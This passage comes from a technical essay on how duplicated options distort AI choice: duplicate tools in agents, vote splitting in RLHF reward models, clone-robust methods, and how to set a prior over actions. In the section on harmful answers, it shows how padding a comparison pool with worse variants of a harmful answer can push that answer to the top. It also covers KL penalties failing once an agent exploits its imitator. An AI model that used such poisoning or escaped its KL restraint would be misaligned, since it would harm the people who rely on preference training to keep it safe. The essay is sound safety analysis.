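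Grouping responses with different meanings can hide dangerous ones. A response might give dangerous instructions in full and end with a refusal, and a program that compared only the endings would group it with the refusals. There may also be no correct grouping. One description of a procedure may be close enough to a second to count as the same, and the second may be close enough to a third, even though the first and third differ in a step that matters.

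### Do duplicated tools change what an agent does?

Tool calls are easier to group, because the wording of the rest of the response doesn't affect how a call is carried out. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) describes how this works under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. The model sees each tool's name, description and expected inputs, then picks a tool and fills in the inputs. Removing a tool from the list rules out every phrasing of a call to it, which a ban on particular strings can't do. But another tool may have the same effect. For example, an agent without a "delete file" tool can still delete files if it has a command line.

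Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, gave models two tools with the same function, description and inputs. GPT-4.1 used the first correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%, while Qwen2.5-7B did so in 76.7% and 0%. These models don't divide their calls evenly between copies, as softmax would. GPT-4.1 used at least one copy correctly in 81.0% of cases, so it must have used both in 12.8%. If the tool transferred money, the duplicate could lead to a second payment. The test included no competing tool, so it doesn't show whether listing a tool twice makes the agent more likely to choose that tool's function.

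*BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models choose among tools from different providers that can do the same job. It used ten groups of five tools, with 100 requests for each group, and rotated the order of the tools. The seven models in the main comparison would have had to change between 25% and 37% of their choices to give all five tools equal shares. The best predictor of a model's choice was how closely a tool's description matched the request.

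As a remedy, they propose selecting the relevant tools and then picking one at random. This is fair to providers of the same service. But if the relevant tools did different things, picking at random would bring back the uniform prior over labels. With three tools for deleting a file and one for asking the user first, deletion would be three times as likely to be picked.

Rajput and colleagues come closest to the red-bus test with their study of Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each. The tasks included sorting bank customers' requests by topic. In 547 cases where both the correct answer and a wrong one had a real chance, they added a paraphrase of the wrong answer. The correct answer's average probability fell only from 65.6% to 64.0%, while Luce's rule predicts a fall to about 49%. The paraphrase received about a third of the two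 wrong wordings' combined probability.

The same cases were also run on two other systems. The table shows how much the odds of the correct answer fell against both wordings of the competing answer combined. Under softmax, a second exact copy of the competing answer would lower the log-odds of the correct answer by ln 2, or 0.69.

| System | Fall in log-odds | Share of full count effect |
|---|---|---|
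| Jev | 0.11 | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-4B-Base, reading the whole list | 0.43 | 62% |
| Kev-4B, scoring each option separately | 0.56 | 81% |

Kev-4B processes each option separately, so it can't detect that two options mean the same thing. Its result is a little below the full effect, presumably because the paraphrases often scored lower than the originals. Jev's behaviour suggests that it processes the options together, though Rajput and colleagues didn't examine its internal workings.

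A model that handles paraphrases well can still be sensitive to the other options on the list. When Rajput and colleagues added unrelated labels to Jev's list to bring it to 255 options, the added labels took only 6.8% of the probability, but the log-odds between the correct answer and its main rival typically moved by about 1. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) reports that such odds also shift in two versions of an open model. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives the example of a survey question about the importance of family, where removing the answer "not at all important", which had almost no probability, might lower a model's probability for "very important" from 84% to 75%.

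It is less clear that similar options compete with each other when they are long texts. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) asked four language models to pick the best of three answers to a prompt. The third answer came either from a close relative of the model that wrote the first answer or from an unrelated model. The log-odds of the second answer over the first were 0.10 higher (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16) when the third came from a relative. If the answers were equally good, a judge that treated the relatives' answers as duplicates would show a shift of 0.69. Within individual prompts, the shift was only 0.03, and its interval included zero. Part of the overall effect may therefore occur because related models do well on the same prompts, rather than because the judges detect that their answers are alike.

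None of these experiments gives an agent a harmful tool under several names alongside a harmless alternative, so there is little evidence on the case that matters most for safety. One could easily test this by listing the harmless tool once and the harmful tool under one, ten or a hundred names, shuffling the order, and recording how often the agent calls the harmful tool under any name.

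## Can near-duplicate answers distort learning from human preferences?

Near-duplicate answers can distort the scores that developers learn from human choices, sometimes enough to rank the less popular answer highest. The worst distortion occurs when people pick their favourite from three or more answers. The usual practice of comparing two answers at a time avoids this, but duplicates still matter when people disagree about what makes a good answer.

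### How a reward model learns from choices

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators read several answers to the same prompt and pick the one they like best. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives each answer y a score U(y), so that a softmax over the scores with a temperature of 1 best predicts the annotators' choices. With two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry model. Developers then fine-tune the language model to earn high scores, usually with a KL penalty whose strength λ is separate from the softmax temperature.

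The reward model uses softmax, so it assumes Luce's condition, IIA. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, give an example like the red and blue buses, with three guesses at someone's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". A reward model that gives all three words the same score predicts that "dog" gets a third of the choices, even if half of people prefer dogs. Pairs of answers are enough to fit the scores, but *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) explains that the resulting predictions for other lists are wrong when people's tastes for different answers are correlated.

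### When the majority splits its vote

Suppose 60% of annotators want one kind of answer, 40% want another, and nobody cares about the wording. If a list contains two answers of the first kind and one of the second, the majority splits its choices between its two answers, so the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. The reward model can match these shares exactly by scoring the minority's answer ln(4/3), or 0.29, higher than the others. If annotators had compared one answer of each kind, the shares would have been 60% and 40%, and the majority's answer would have scored 0.41 higher.

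Xu and colleagues work out when this reversal happens. Suppose each list contains n answers sampled from the language model, and a fraction s of its answers are of the majority's kind. That kind gets the lower score if the share of annotators who prefer it is below

F = (s − sⁿ) / (1 − sⁿ − (1 − s)ⁿ)

F is the average fraction of answers that are of the majority's kind, on lists that contain both kinds. If the two kinds had equal scores, softmax would predict that annotators pick the majority's kind from these lists with average frequency F. If they pick it less often, the best fit scores it below the other kind. The table gives the share of annotators who must prefer a kind of answer for it to avoid the lower score.

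| Answers per list | s = 50% | s = 60% | s = 80% | s = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 53% | 60% | 63% |
| 4 | 50% | 56% | 66% | 71% |
| 10 | 50% | 60% | 78% | 85% |

With pairs, a simple majority is always enough. With longer lists, the majority needed rises as the language model gets better at producing what most people want, because more of the good answers then compete with each other. At s = 80%, a 60% majority only ties when lists have three answers and loses when they have four.

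Xu and colleagues prove that below this threshold, the fine-tuned model ends up giving only the minority's kind of answer as the data grow. The result is this extreme partly because the KL penalty in their set-up becomes negligible relative to the reward as more data arrive. With a fixed penalty, the damage depends on λ. If the reference model gives the majority's kind of answer 80% of the time, a score gap of 0.29 in the wrong direction lowers that to 75% at λ = 1, 18% at λ = 0.1 and 1% at λ = 0.05. The same failure affects direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that fits the language model to the choices without a separate reward model.

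### A test with one question

To test whether this happens with real text, Xu and colleagues trained reward models based on PaLM 2 XXS, a small Google language model. They used a single prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", with answers from GPT-3.5, which were usually brief, and GPT-4, which were usually more informative. GPT-4 also served as the annotators. In 70% of cases, they told it to choose as someone who wanted to learn more, and in the rest as someone who wanted a concise answer. It picked GPT-4's answers about 70% of the time, however many of them were on the list.

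A reward model trained on 800 pairs, each with one GPT-3.5 answer and one GPT-4 answer, predicted the choice correctly in about 70% of 1,000 test pairs. Another was trained on 800 lists, each with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers. Its accuracy on the same test was below 50%, worse than guessing, and it tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher.

The theory predicts this result. GPT-4 wrote 75% of the answers on every four-answer list, so its answers needed more than 75% of the choices to score higher, and they got about 70%. But the experiment used only one prompt and simulated annotators, and the researchers set the three-to-one ratio themselves. It shows that the failure can occur in a neural network trained on ordinary text, but not how often it occurs in practice. Ordinary pairwise training, which most developers use, did not fail in this experiment.

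### Turning longer lists into pairs

Developers have reasons to show annotators more than two answers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning, reports that pairwise choices can't reveal what different types of annotators want, and that identifying the types requires rankings of three or more answers. Longer lists also arise in ordinary use, for example when a customer-service worker sends one of several replies suggested by a model.

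Developers often convert rankings into pairs before training, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026). Converting them solves the problem in the example with shares of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Everyone in the majority ranks both of their answers above the minority's answer, so each of the two beats it in 60% of comparisons.

The conversion fails if annotators only name their favourite and developers record it as having beaten every other answer. The first majority answer then beats the minority's answer in 30% of cases and loses to it in 40%. In the other 30%, the second majority answer wins, so the data contain no comparison between the first majority answer and the minority's. The minority's answer therefore wins four sevenths of the recorded comparisons between the two, and its score is again higher by ln(4/3). Xu and colleagues suggest converting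 choices into pairs as a possible remedy, but warn that it may have its own flaws.

### When probability serves as the score

The second failure that Xu and colleagues describe affects even pairwise data. A method called inclusive learning uses no separate reward model and instead scores each answer by the logarithm of its probability under the language model. It aims for answers that reflect the range of people's preferences, so if 60% of people prefer one kind of answer, the model should give that kind 60% of the time.

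Suppose the preferred kind has 10 equivalent phrasings and the other kind has M. Annotators choose the preferred kind in 60% of mixed pairs, so the method makes each of its phrasings 1.5 times as probable as each phrasing of the other kind. Adding up the phrasings gives the preferred kind a total probability of

(10 × 1.5) / (10 × 1.5 + M) = 15/(15 + M)

This is 60% when M is 10, as intended, but 13% when M is 100 and 1.5% when M is 1,000. The method learns correctly from the comparisons but applies the result to each string separately, which brings back the count effect. The standard method avoids this because the reference model's probabilities already divide each meaning's weight among its phrasings.

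Xu and colleagues expect inclusive learning to favour long answers. An idea that takes a thousand words can be phrased in far more ways than one that takes ten, so the model would tend to express the longer idea even if most people preferred the shorter one. They prove that a related method, sequence likelihood calibration, has the same flaw.

### Pairwise scores depend on the pool

Pairwise training avoids vote splitting, but its scores still depend on which answers developers put in the comparison pool. Halpern and colleagues show that with enough data and a flexible enough reward model, an answer's rank depends on its Borda score, which is the chance that a random annotator prefers that answer to a random one from the pool. This is because, at the best fit, every answer's predicted average win rate equals its observed one, and a higher reward score always means a higher predicted win rate.

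*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) gives an example in which duplicating an answer changes the winner. From best to worst, 40% of annotators tend to rank the answers a, b, c, another 30% tend to rank them c, a, b, and the remaining 30% tend to rank them b, c, a. With some randomness in each choice, a beats b 64% of the time, b beats c 64% of the time and c beats a 55% of the time. The table gives each answer's average win rate, counting a comparison with itself or its own copy as half a win.

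| Answer | One copy of c in the pool | Two copies of c |
|---|---|---|
| a | 53% | 51% |
| b | 50% | 53% |
| c | 47% | 48% |

Adding the second copy of c moves b into first place, because b does well against c and is now compared with it more often. Before the copy is added, the fitted score of a is 0.12 higher than that of b. Afterward, b is ahead by 0.10. Differences this small can matter after fine-tuning. If a and b are equally likely under the reference model and λ is 0.05, the fine-tuned model produces a about 11 times as often as b before the copy is added, and b about 7 times as often as a afterward.

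Duplicates can therefore help the duplicated option under softmax choice, hurt it in choices from a long list, and, in pairwise training, help whichever answers beat it most often. The pairwise effect depends on annotators disagreeing. If all annotators chose by softmax from the same underlying scores, the fit would recover those scores from any pool with enough comparisons.

Developers sometimes replace the votes on each pair of answers with the majority's choice before training. Answers are then ranked by how many others they beat, which Halpern and colleagues identify as another voting method, the Copeland rule. This doesn't stop duplicates from changing the ranking. In the example, a, b and c each beat one other answer, but adding a second copy of c gives b two wins and first place.

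Halpern and colleagues expect near-duplicates to be common because a language model's answers tend to cluster around a few ideas and styles. So the number of versions of an answer in the pool depends on sampling and filtering as well as on what people like. Developers can easily merge exact copies, but paraphrases are harder to catch.

### Two conditions called IIA

Xu and colleagues criticize RLHF for assuming IIA, while Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, criticize it for violating IIA. Both are right, because they use "IIA" for different conditions. The first criticism concerns Luce's IIA, which requires that the ratio between two options' choice probabilities not depend on what other options are available. A reward model satisfies this by construction. The second concerns IIA in voting theory, which requires that a group's choice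 between a and b depend only on how each member ranks a against b.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues illustrate the second condition with five people choosing a colour. Two of them rank red first, green second and blue third. The other three rank blue first, red second and green third. Between red and blue alone, blue wins by three votes to two. When green is added, red gets 7 votes across all the pairs, blue gets 6 and green gets 2. A reward model trained on these pairs therefore scores red highest, although everyone's preference between red and blue is unchanged.

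The paper confirms this with Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model, and 2,048 artificial comparisons. After ordinary RLHF without a KL penalty, the model almost always answered "blue" when the data covered two colours and "red" when the data covered three.

In voting theory, candidates are clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them. Red and green are clones by this definition, even though everyone prefers red and the two don't have the same consequences. Green helps red because it is a slightly worse version of red, so it gives red an extra win from every voter but gives blue one from only three.

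### Weighting answers by how unusual they are

Procaccia and colleagues call a training method robust to approximate clones if adding a close enough copy of an answer barely changes the scores. For any tolerance δ, there must be a distance ε such that if the new answer lies within ε of an existing one, their scores are within δ of each other and no existing answer's score moves by more than δ. The definition assumes that the data reflect the population's true win rates before and after the addition. Standard pairwise training fails this test, as the example with a, b and c shows.

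Their remedy gives each answer a weight. They represent answers as points in a space where similar texts lie close together, and assign every location to the nearest answer in the pool. An answer's weight is the fraction of the space assigned to it. In training, each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights.

Suppose three answers lie at the corners (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1) of a square. Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third answer at (0.9,1) changes the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The third answer now gets 0.025 and its copy gets 0.395, so their combined weight rises from 0.375 to 0.42. This rise shrinks as the copy gets closer to the original. With exact copies, as in the example with a, b and c, the two copies of c share its old weight and a stays in first place.

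Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted method is robust to near-duplicates if no annotator's opinion changes too abruptly between nearby answers. They tested it on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o mini, which also simulated three types of annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With standard training, adding near-duplicates changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art. With the weights, the topics' average scores stayed roughly the same. The test used one prompt and a pool of answers built to contain near-duplicates, and they say it doesn't show how common the problem is.

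These weights act as a prior over answers that is uniform over the chosen space. As with LESS, the robotics model that divides by density, the result depends on how the designer measures similarity, and unusual items can have a lot of influence. An answer unlike all the others gets a large weight, so every other answer's score depends heavily on how it compares with that one.

Their paper also contains an impossibility result about differences between people rather than clones. Suppose everyone in one population values b more than a by ln 2. In another, half the people value b vastly more than a, and the other half value b about ln 2 less than a. Both populations choose a over b a third of the time. Because these choices look the same, no method can reliably recover people's average scores from them, however much data it has.

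### Choosing a group, then a member

In the 1934 election for governor of Oregon, two Republicans split about 60% of the vote and a Democrat won. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to introduce two standards for voting rules. Independence of clones requires that adding or removing a clone never changes which group of clones the winner comes from. Composition consistency also requires the rule to pick the same winner as it would if it were applied first to the groups, with each treated as a single candidate, and then to the members of the winning group.

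To see the difference, suppose twelve voters have these rankings:

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | a₁ | a₂ | b | c |
| 2 | a₂ | a₁ | b | c |
| 4 | b | c | a₂ | a₁ |
| 3 | c | a₂ | a₁ | b |

If the candidate with the most first places wins, b wins with four, although a₁ would have had five without its clone. The single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, is independent of clones. It eliminates a₂ and then c, so a₁ wins. Yet nine of the twelve voters prefer a₂ to a₁, so a composition-consistent rule that picks the group of a₁ and a₂ must choose a₂.

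For language models, the second standard matters if two versions of an answer differ in a detail such as a safety warning. A method that satisfies only the first standard could pick the right kind of answer but the wrong version.

Berker and colleagues show how to make any voting rule composition-consistent, provided it treats candidates alike. The procedure arranges the clones in a tree of groups and subgroups, then applies the original rule at each branch from the top down. It keeps several desirable properties, including equal treatment of voters. They also prove that a rule that outputs a full ranking instead of a winner cannot both treat voters equally and be composition-consistent, unless the number of voters is odd.

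The procedure has no effect unless the votes contain clones, and two versions of a candidate don't count as clones if even one voter ranks another candidate between them. With thousands of annotators each comparing only a few answers, exact clones would be hard to find. Berker and colleagues leave RLHF methods based on such rules to future work.

### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery avoids the need to find the clones first. It gives probabilities π to the answers so that, against any other set of probabilities π′, a random person is at least as likely to prefer the answer drawn from π as the reverse:

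Σ π(a)·M(a,b)·π′(b) ≥ 0

The sum runs over all pairs of answers, and M(a,b) is the share of people who prefer a to b minus the share who prefer b to a. If a majority prefers one answer to each of the others, that answer gets probability 1. In the colour example, blue gets probability 1 whether or not green is among the answers.

If there is no such answer, the lottery mixes several. For Procaccia and colleagues' three answers, it assigns 42.5% to a, 15% to b and 42.5% to c. Adding a copy of c leaves the probabilities of a and b unchanged, and the two copies share c's 42.5%. Nobody has to label the copies as alike in advance, because they have the same win rates against every other answer.

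Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that Nash learning from human feedback, a family of methods that train a model to win comparisons against any rival model, aims at the maximal lottery. In their experiment with Gemma, one such method answered "blue" almost every time with two colours and with three. When the preferences formed a cycle, it gave each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF settled on a single colour. The test was easy because it had only three possible one-word answers and the method used win rates taken directly from the data. With free text, a model has to estimate how people would compare answers that nobody has rated, and it might misjudge paraphrases.

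### When could a harmful answer gain?

Vote splitting could help a harmful answer if the safe answers resemble each other and annotators pick one favourite from a list. Suppose a list has three similar refusals and one harmful answer, and 70% of annotators prefer a refusal. Each refusal gets about 23% of the votes and the harmful answer gets 30%, so the harmful answer's learned score is 0.25 higher than each refusal's. If the harmful answer has a probability of 1% under the reference model, fine-tuning raises that probability to 11% at λ = 0.1 and 61% at λ = 0.05. If the scores were learned from pairwise comparisons instead, the probability would fall to about 0.0002% at λ = 0.1.

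The example assumes that 30% of annotators prefer the harmful answer, perhaps because the harm is hard to spot. One harmful answer among n can score highest only if more than 1/n of annotators choose it. If 5% choose it, the list would need more than 20 answers for it to score highest, so vote splitting is mainly a danger when annotators are often fooled.

In pairwise training, a harmful answer gains from copies of an answer that it beats easily. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a careful answer to a persuasive but harmful one. The careful answer beats an evasive one 75% of the time, and the harmful answer beats it 90% of the time. With one copy of each in the pool, the careful answer has the highest average win rate, at 62% to the harmful answer's 60%, counting each answer's comparison with itself as 50%. Adding a second copy of the evasive answer puts the harmful one ahead, at 67.5% to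 65%. A model that often gives evasive answers could fill the pool with such copies without anyone intending it.

Someone who can add answers to the pool could also do this on purpose, by adding worse versions of the harmful answer, as green was a worse version of red. Suppose 10% of annotators prefer the harmful answer to the safe one, and everyone prefers it to its worse versions. Nine such versions are enough to give the harmful answer a higher average win rate than the safe one. If only 1% prefer the harmful answer to the safe one, 99 are enough. The added versions have to be visibly worse, because exact copies would only tie with the original and give it half a win each.

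A maximal lottery would choose a safe answer in all of these examples, because a majority prefers it to the harmful one and to any evasive or worse version. The lottery would not protect against the harmful answer if a majority preferred it.

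## Where should the prior over actions come from?

A fixed prior p stops relabelling from changing an agent's behaviour, but somebody still has to choose the weights. Fixing the prior mostly moves the arbitrary step from the list of options to p, since any prior amounts to plain counting on some longer list, as Gottwald and Braun's elementary options show. But the weights no longer change by accident when someone edits the list of options, and people can argue about them by appealing to the consequences of actions, the agent's habits, what humans do or a designer's judgment of the risks.

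### Equal shares of what?

The oldest answer is to treat possibilities as equally likely unless there is a reason to favour one. Under this rule, as stated in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, each of K mutually exclusive events gets a probability of 1/K when nothing is known about how likely they are. But K depends on how someone lists the events.

Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, use next week's weather as an example. Someone who assigns equal probability to each possibility gives Sunday 1/2 if the possibilities are "Sunday will be the hottest day" and "it won't", but 1/7 if they are the seven days. Applying the two-way division to each day in turn gives seven probabilities that add up to 3.5, although only one day can be hotter than all the others. Assigning equal probabilities is therefore inconsistent unless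 something else fixes the partition first.

In the weather example, the seven-way list is preferable because the days are similar to one another. Actions seldom divide into such interchangeable units. A few years of weather records would also correct a bad starting probability, whereas the prior over actions keeps affecting the choices of a KL-regularized agent with a fixed λ, even when the agent knows every payoff exactly.

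### People lean towards equal shares

Asking people for the weights doesn't avoid the problem, because their answers also depend on how the cases are listed. Fox and Rottenstreich asked some people whether Sunday would be hotter than every other day, and others whether the hottest day would be Sunday. The first wording suggests two cases, that Sunday is the hottest day or that it isn't, while the second suggests seven, one for each day. Across three questions of this kind, 49% of the people who saw the second type of wording answered with an equal share of the longer list (1/7 in the Sunday question), compared with 19% of those who saw the first.

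The original samples for these questions were small, at 41 and 53 people. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of the studies with 603 Americans and found mostly weaker effects. The table gives the average estimates. An equal split between two cases would be 50% in every row.

| Question | Two-case wording | Wording that suggests all cases | Equal share of all cases |
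|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, one day of seven | 31.9% | 26.7% | 14% |
| Sports, one case of seven | 27.7% | 25.1% | 14% |
| Business, one case of thirty | 19.8% | 18.0% | 3% |
| Weather, five days of seven | 56.8% | 66.9% | 71% |
| Job applicant, one of ten | 59.9% | 47.5% | 10% |

The difference for sports was significant in one of two tests, and the difference for business was significant in neither. In the question about five days, the longer list *raised* the estimates, so the effect isn't just that mentioning more cases makes people more doubtful. In the last row, people had read part of the applicant's recommendation letter, and the wording still shifted their answers by 12 points. Many people also chose their own partition. With the two-case wording of the first question, 34% gave an answer close to 1/7 and only 19% gave one close to 1/2.

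The evidence is weaker for choices. In the original experiment, 23% of people took a risky bet over a smaller sure payment when the wording suggested two cases, and 11% did when it suggested more. When Ding and Feldman repeated the experiment, the figures were 21% and 24%, and they detected no effect of the wording. They also mention an experiment in which the way sweets were sorted into bowls affected which ones people took. One attempt to repeat that experiment failed and another succeeded.

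*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) reports five studies in which the bias shrank as people knew more about the subject, though top experts in decision analysis still showed it. Fox and Clemen suspect that people start from equal shares of the listed events and then adjust too little. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* similarly models a judged probability as a weighted sum of a person's support for the event and a term for their prior belief.

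Suppose an expert's answers are 80% considered opinion and 20% equal shares across the listed categories, and in the expert's considered opinion harmful actions deserve a weight of 1%. On a form that lists "harmful" and "harmless", the expert would give harm 10.8%. The total for harm would be 15.8% if the form listed three kinds of harm and one harmless category, and 2.8% if it listed one harmful category and nine harmless ones. The count effect would then enter p through the questionnaire. Asking for a range instead of a single number doesn't avoid this, since *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports that people's lower and upper probabilities also shift with the partition.

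People may also count cases when they revise their answers. Fox and Levav, in *Partition–Edit–Count*, argue that people typically divide the possibilities into interchangeable cases, remove those that new information rules out, and count the rest. Grouping the cases differently changed their participants' answers.

### Equal weight for each distinct consequence

A designer can at least keep the number of labels from affecting the prior by merging labels that lead to the same consequences, giving each distinct consequence equal weight, and dividing that weight among its labels. Zhong and colleagues' shortened action lists come close to this. Under such a prior, splitting the bus option into red and blue buses doesn't change the total probability of taking a bus.

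The procedure needs a test of whether two consequences are the same, and even with a perfect test, the prior still depends on how many distinct consequences there are. Suppose an agent can ask the user what to do or delete any one of 99 files. Losing one file is different from losing another, so deletion gets 99% of the weight. If the designer describes all 99 consequences as "a file is lost", deletion gets 50%. Both descriptions are accurate, and the choice between them depends on how much the differences between the files matter, which is a question about values.

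Nobody has observed what an untried action does, so the designer must predict its consequences or leave it off the list. If the designer predicts "something new", this source gives the action as much prior weight as the most familiar one.

### The agent's own average behaviour

In rational inattention, p is the chooser's own average behaviour. Reinforcement learning has a practical counterpart in which the agent learns its prior, called a default policy, from its own actions. As Tirumala and colleagues describe it, a second model trains on what the agent does and adjusts p to maximize

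Σ π(a)·ln p(a)

The agent meanwhile pays the usual KL penalty for departing from p.

If the default policy has the same information as the agent and enough capacity, the best p is π itself. The penalty is then zero and no longer restrains the agent. To see how this happens, suppose the payoffs stay fixed and the agent and its default take turns adjusting fully to each other. Starting from a prior p₀, the agent's choice probabilities after k rounds are proportional to

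p₀(a)·exp(k·U(a)/λ)

which is the result of a single round at a price of λ/k. The habitual walker, with λ = 1, takes a taxi 34% of the time in the first round and 98% in the fifth. A default that keeps relearning therefore lowers the effective price of leaving the original prior, although nobody has changed λ.

The usual remedy is to withhold information from the default policy. Tirumala and colleagues cite earlier work in which the agent was given the task's identity and the default was not. The default therefore learns the average behaviour across tasks, much as p in rational inattention averages over states. It can transfer useful behaviour from one task to the next, and the agent is still penalized for departing from the average.

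Bad habits carry over in the same way. Suppose an agent divides its time equally among ten kinds of task. It uses a harmful shortcut 90% of the time in one of them, where the shortcut scores well, and never in the others. A single default for all tasks would then give the shortcut a weight of 9%. On a new task where all actions have the same payoff, the agent would use the shortcut 9% of the time, whatever weight its designers originally gave it.

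If the prior p is the agent's average behaviour, an action the agent has never taken has a prior probability of zero, so its probability stays at zero in the next round. A rationally inattentive chooser avoids this because it takes up an unused option if doing so would make it better off. An agent that learns its prior only from its own past actions doesn't make this correction, although a neural network may give an unfamiliar action some probability because it resembles a familiar one.

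### What the market already buys

A prior taken from a record of human behaviour has an advantage over one taken from a list of labels, because its frequencies measure how often people did each thing. If half of the recorded trips were by bus, buses get a total weight of 50%, however many bus colours the log distinguishes.

Economists have an argument for using such records. In *Social Learning and Selective Attention* (Caplin, Leahy and Matějka, 2015), buyers don't know which product suits them. They infer from past market shares how common different tastes are, then pay for information about their own. Market shares eventually settle, and each product's share then equals its average probability of being chosen, which is the p of rational inattention. An economist could therefore get p from the sales figures. The buyers use the shares to form beliefs about tastes rather than as p itself,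 and the equality results from their choices.

Under the mutual-information cost, the long-run shares are also those that buyers would produce if they knew exactly how common each taste was and could choose only among the products still on sale to somebody. The second condition matters a great deal. In one of the paper's examples, each product is the favourite of one type of buyer, who values it λ·ln 2 more than any other product. The table shows the five most common types.

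| Product | Buyers who would like it best | Market share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 47% |
| 2 | 9% | 32% |
| 3 | 8% | 18% |
| 4 | 7% | 3% |
| 5 | 6% | 0% |

The remaining products also have zero shares, so 66% of buyers would be happiest with a product that nobody buys. The shares overstate how much people like the leading products. The zeros result from the effort of looking and are weak evidence about quality.

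### Models that imitate people

For language models, the record of human behaviour is text, and p is a model trained to predict it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats this reference model as a Bayesian prior over texts. The "evidence" is the assumption that the text is optimal, and fine-tuning approximates the posterior. The posterior can only be as trustworthy as the prior, and the model that supplies the prior differs from the people it imitates.

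Cohen and colleagues show that this difference can make the KL penalty ineffective. Imitation training makes KL(people‖imitator) small and fine-tuning limits KL(agent‖imitator), but neither limits KL(agent‖people), the divergence that matters for safety. If people never take a certain action and the imitator gives it a probability of 1%, KL(people‖imitator) is only 0.01 nats. But if an agent copies the imitator exactly, KL(agent‖people) is infinite even though KL(agent‖imitator) is zero.

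Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable way of behaving and halves its initial weight for each extra bit in the program that describes it. Take any program that fits the human data. It has a twin that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and then switches to pursuing the agent's reward. If describing the switch takes Δ extra bits, the twin has at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. Past data can't lower this ratio, because both programs have made the same predictions so far. Once the event occurs, an agent can follow the twin for the rest of its life at a total cost of at most

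Δ·ln 2 nats

For Δ = 20, this is 13.9 nats.

The bound is tight enough to worry about only if Δ is small, which requires short descriptions of the new event, the reward, and a number that combines the target reward with the imitator's past predictions. More training data helps very little, because the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. For the result to be dangerous, near-maximal reward must also be harmful, and the agent must be capable enough to find a way to get it.

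Real language models are not ideal imitators, and Cohen and colleagues say that present systems are too weak to show the failure exactly as described. Their experiment with the silent teacher supports part of the argument, since the agent turned a small weight on a simple, unlikely behaviour into a habit, but it did not test the claim that high-reward strategies tend to be simple. The damage was mild but noticeable. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the original model's conversations to the 10-nat teacher's in 85% of comparisons and to the 20-nat teacher's in 89%. I don't think this shows that a KL penalty is useless, but it looks least reliable in novel situations, where people would most want it to work.

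Their proposed repair is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the human demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. It asks a human for help with the remaining probability. Suppose three plausible models give an odd action probabilities of 2%, 0.5% and 0%, and give the rest to the ordinary action. An equal mixture would give the odd action 0.83%. The pessimistic imitator gives it zero, gives the ordinary action 98%, and asks for help 2% of the time.

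If the true demonstrator is in the plausible set, the pessimistic imitator gives no action more weight than the demonstrator would. An agent within a given KL budget of the imitator is then within the same budget of the demonstrator, and anything the demonstrator would never do stays impossible for the agent. A large enough set contains the true demonstrator with high probability, but a larger set also leads to more requests for help. A bigger obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating the set with several trained models, but hesitate to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible.

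### A designer's weights on groups

A designer can also set the weight for each group of actions directly, for example 70% for reading files, 29.99% for editing them and 0.01% for destroying them. The designer then divides each group's weight among its members, either equally or according to human records, so that new labels for old actions don't change the group totals.

Tirumala and colleagues' two-level agents have a similar structure. In some versions, the default policy has a fixed distribution over abstract actions, such as a standard normal, and a lower level learns to turn each abstract action into movement. The designer then doesn't have to assign a weight to every movement. But training determines which movements the abstract actions produce, so fixing the weights of abstract actions doesn't fix the weight of any particular movement. Someone who wants a guaranteed limit on the probability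 of destructive actions has to group actions by what they do.

The main weakness of a prior set by a designer is that it relies on the designer's judgment. The designer has to put each action in the right group, and a tool called "clean up" may belong with the destructive ones. The weights may also depend on how the actions are divided into categories, a bias that Fox and Clemen found in experts. A simple check is to ask for the weights twice, once with harmful actions as a single category and once with them split into several. If the total weight on harmful actions differs, the choice of categories has influenced the answer.

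A designer can also reserve some weight for "anything else", so that a new action takes its weight from the reserve and the existing options keep theirs. But people tend to misjudge such a category. Fox and Clemen relate their results to the "pruning bias" in fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways a system can fail. When someone removes branches, people move too little of those branches' probability to "all other causes".

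### Is zero weight safe?

If the prior gives an action zero weight, the action is never chosen, however high its payoff. Whether that is right depends on why the weight is zero. A designer may have excluded the action because it is harmful. The action may also be missing from the record of past choices because people avoid it, because they never had the opportunity to take it, or because the record is short.

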